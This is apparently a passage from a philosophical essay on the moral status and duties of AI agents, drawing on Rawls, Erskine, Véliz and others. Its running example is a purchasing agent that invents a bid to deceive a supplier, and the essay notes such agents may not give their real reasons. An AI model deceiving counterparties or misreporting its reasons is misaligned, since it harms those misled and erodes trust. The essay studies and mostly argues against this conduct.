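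The conclusion is also stronger than the premises justify. If a robot has no duties, it has no duty to bring about the best results. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, agree that today's autonomous systems are not moral agents, and they consider what "ought" could then mean. A toaster ought to toast bread in the sense that a toaster that doesn't is defective. In that sense, an armed robot ought to fire on a civilian if an authorised officer orders it to. This is plainly not a moral "ought", so the argument can at most show that we should prefer robots to bring about the best results.

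The invented bid does badly even by that standard, because the company gained roughly what the supplier lost, and a supplier that discovers the lie will be slower to trust honest buyers. The argument therefore does not justify the company in building an agent that pursues low prices regardless of what happens to others. It would support an agent that lied when the benefits to everyone were large enough, such as when a cheap delivery would keep a hospital open.

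### What the builders may do

Talbot and colleagues did not conclude that people may always build robots that follow consequentialism. Builders are moral agents, so moral prohibitions limit what they may design. A man who rigs a machine to push people off a bridge has arranged a killing, even if the machine had no duty not to push.

The constraint against harming may be weaker, however, for people who program machines. Talbot and colleagues suggested that it could be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent chance of death for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing a billion headaches. They suggested that the reason to provide a benefit shrinks in proportion to its probability, while the constraint against harming may shrink faster. If a self-driving car will very rarely have to choose between respecting rights and getting the best results,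 its makers may often be justified in ignoring the constraint when they program it.

Francis and Karhu find it surprising that reasons against harming work so differently from reasons to benefit. They also point out that the argument is much weaker for a company that sells many cars. Suppose each of 100,000 cars has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting into such a situation. The chance that none of them does is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.0045 per cent. The company can be almost certain that it is arranging to violate someone's rights. The developer of a language model is in the same position if thousands of firms use the model to negotiate.

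Even so, Francis and Karhu think a builder may sometimes program a machine to do what a person in the same situation may not do. In their main example, three unconscious patients have a disease that will soon develop into one of three forms, each equally likely. Each form is harmless to a different patient and kills the other two. A drug would kill the patient who would have lived and save the other two. Once a doctor knows which form has developed, giving the drug means knowingly killing a particular healthy patient. But programming a medical robot beforehand to give the drug whichever form develops cuts each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three, so all three would have reason to agree to it.

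This example is persuasive because the programming improves every patient's prospects. The company could not give its suppliers the same justification for an agent that invents bids, because such an agent makes each of them worse off on average. The builders' duties therefore restore almost all of the prohibition on deceiving suppliers, even if the agent itself is exempt.

### Persons who cannot feel

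Others think that unusual powers change what a being owes and what others owe it, but do not remove its status. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from the philosopher John Rawls's account of citizens as persons with two moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good, an idea of what is worth living for. They argue that a machine could have both powers without being sentient, and would then be a person with valid claims of its own.

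They do not expect these powers to emerge without deliberate design. Both powers also belong to someone who persists over time. A model that ran for only a few minutes could in principle feel something, but it is much less clear that it could have a conception of the good. A machine might therefore have either sentience or personhood without the other.

They describe four ways to respond to the possibility of such persons:

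- Revise: add sentience to Rawls's requirements.
- Reject: give up his account for another account of what a person is.
- Extend: give artificial persons the same rights and responsibilities as human beings.
- Rethink: accept them as persons, but work out afresh what they and human beings owe one another.

Rawls wanted an account of citizenship that did not depend on doctrines that reasonable people dispute, and reasonable people dispute the importance of sentience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore argue against Revise and Reject. They argue against Extend because artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same person over time, what they need to continue existing, and why they cooperate. For example, one vote per person would be a poor rule if a citizen could make 300 copies of itself before an election. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour Rethink.

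A critic can ask what a person without feelings has to lose. If someone breaks a promise to such a person, its plans may fail, but it will not be disappointed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that human dignity comes from our ability to reason and pursue our own aims, not from qualities we share with shrimp. People object to being deceived even if they will never discover it, which supports this view. But everyone who makes this objection can feel, so it does not show that a being incapable of feeling would have the same complaint.

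*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that an agent's protection against convenient lies depends on its being an agent, whether or not it is human, while the duty to promote others' happiness does not obviously depend on their agency. If so, the supplier might owe the purchasing agent honesty but have no reason to care about its welfare. The argument relies on the principle that people should act only on reasons that everyone could act on. This principle may show that the supplier would be wrong to lie, but a further argument is needed to show that the lie would wrong the purchasing agent.

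### Permissions, duties and the right to decide

A machine can also have fewer permissions than a person because it lacks certain powers. Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, considers robots that behave as well as people but have no consciousness or emotions. He denies that they always have the same moral reasons as a person in the same situation.

In Ho's example, Jane falls on the stairs and is in pain but not seriously hurt. Charlie, a stranger, comes over to help. She waves him away, but he might help her anyway. Ho thinks this can be justified because Charlie and Jane are participants in human relationships, in Strawson's sense, and participants have reason to show one another concern. A robot lacks that reason. Helping people against their wishes needs a justification, so the same act could be permissible for Charlie but not for a robot.

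The difference matters only in close cases, since other reasons can outweigh Charlie's. If Jane were bleeding heavily, her need would justify help from either of them. But the example undermines the idea that a machine without human powers must be freer than we are. Suppose the supplier's manager is exhausted and about to accept a ruinous price. A human buyer might refuse to sign until the manager has slept, even if the manager protests. On Ho's view, the purchasing agent would have a weaker case for overruling him.

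Ho also says that a robot that watched a child drown would be morally faulty, even if it could not think about reasons. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, requires more. To bear duties, an agent must be able to deliberate, understand the likely outcomes of its actions, evaluate its reasons and act on the result. Human beings usually meet these conditions, and she argues that states and other organisations can too, without being copies of individual people. A moral agent can have a duty to perform a particular act only if it also has the means and the freedom to do so.

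Erskine's conditions allow machines to have duties in principle, but she argues that current machines have none because they lack what she calls reflexive autonomy. Her examples include ChatGPT and an armed robotic sentry tested in Korea. Today's language-model agents plan further ahead than these systems and revise their plans, but an agent can revise a plan without evaluating whether its reasons are good. Erskine also warns that treating machines as moral agents too soon misplaces responsibility that belongs to people.

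Even a machine that met these conditions might not be the right one to make a decision. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, assumes that machines like her unfeeling robot could be moral agents, but argues that we should sometimes prefer a conscious decision-maker. Her reason is that the machine would lack felt emotions and would not be a moral patient, not that it would judge worse. She thinks these differences matter when a decision involves a relationship or certain kinds of responsibility.

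For example, a company might reasonably let software choose between two brands of screws but want a person to decide whether to drop a supplier that will go bankrupt without the company's orders. The supplier might want the decision to come from someone who can feel how serious it is. This argument is weaker where people mainly want accuracy, as they may with a medical diagnosis. Miller raises a related doubt about whether robots can hold official roles. Someone who holds such a role is subject to the authority of others, so if people can control robots but have no authority over them, robots cannot hold these roles in any deep sense.

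### Statuses and powers

The table lists the main statuses, a power that someone thinks each requires, and how the purchasing agent compares.

| Status | Power it may require | Who proposes this | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim not to suffer | Conscious satisfaction or suffering | Torrance | Unknown, and its emails could not show it |
| Claim not to hear convenient lies | Agency | *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* | Depends on the level of agency required |
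| Full standing as a person | A sense of justice and a conception of the good | Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | Lacks it, on their view |
| Moral duties | Evaluating its reasons and acting on the result | Erskine | Lacks it, on her view, but researchers could test for parts of it |
| Moral duties | Self-government and responsiveness to reasons, which depend on feeling | Véliz | Lacks it, on her view |
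| Attributability | Cares that its acts express | Shoemaker | Has stable tendencies, perhaps no cares |
| Answerability | Sincere reasons, oriented towards moral standards | *Should Care Robots Answer?* | Gives reasons, but not reliably its real ones |
| Accountability | Knowledge and control | Watson | Had access to the facts, but its control is in dispute |
| Deserved punishment | The capacity to suffer | Sparrow | Unknown |
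| Legal duties | Reasoning about the law and adjusting to it | O'Keefe and colleagues | Probably has enough |
| An official role | Being subject to authority | Miller | Is under the company's control, perhaps not its authority |

These powers may depend on one another. If Véliz is right that responsibility requires self-government and responsiveness to reasons, and that both require feeling, then a machine that cannot feel would have no moral duties and no responsibility of any kind that presupposes them. A single verdict of "exempt" would then be nearly correct, since only statuses that legislators can create, such as legal duties, would clearly remain.

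The main objection to that verdict is that companies seem to have duties without having feelings. Véliz could answer that their members feel on their behalf. The purchasing agent's managers could similarly read its messages and object to a lie before it reached the supplier. If the agent had to wait for their approval, the company would have the sensitivity to the supplier's interests that Véliz requires, but the agent would still lack it.
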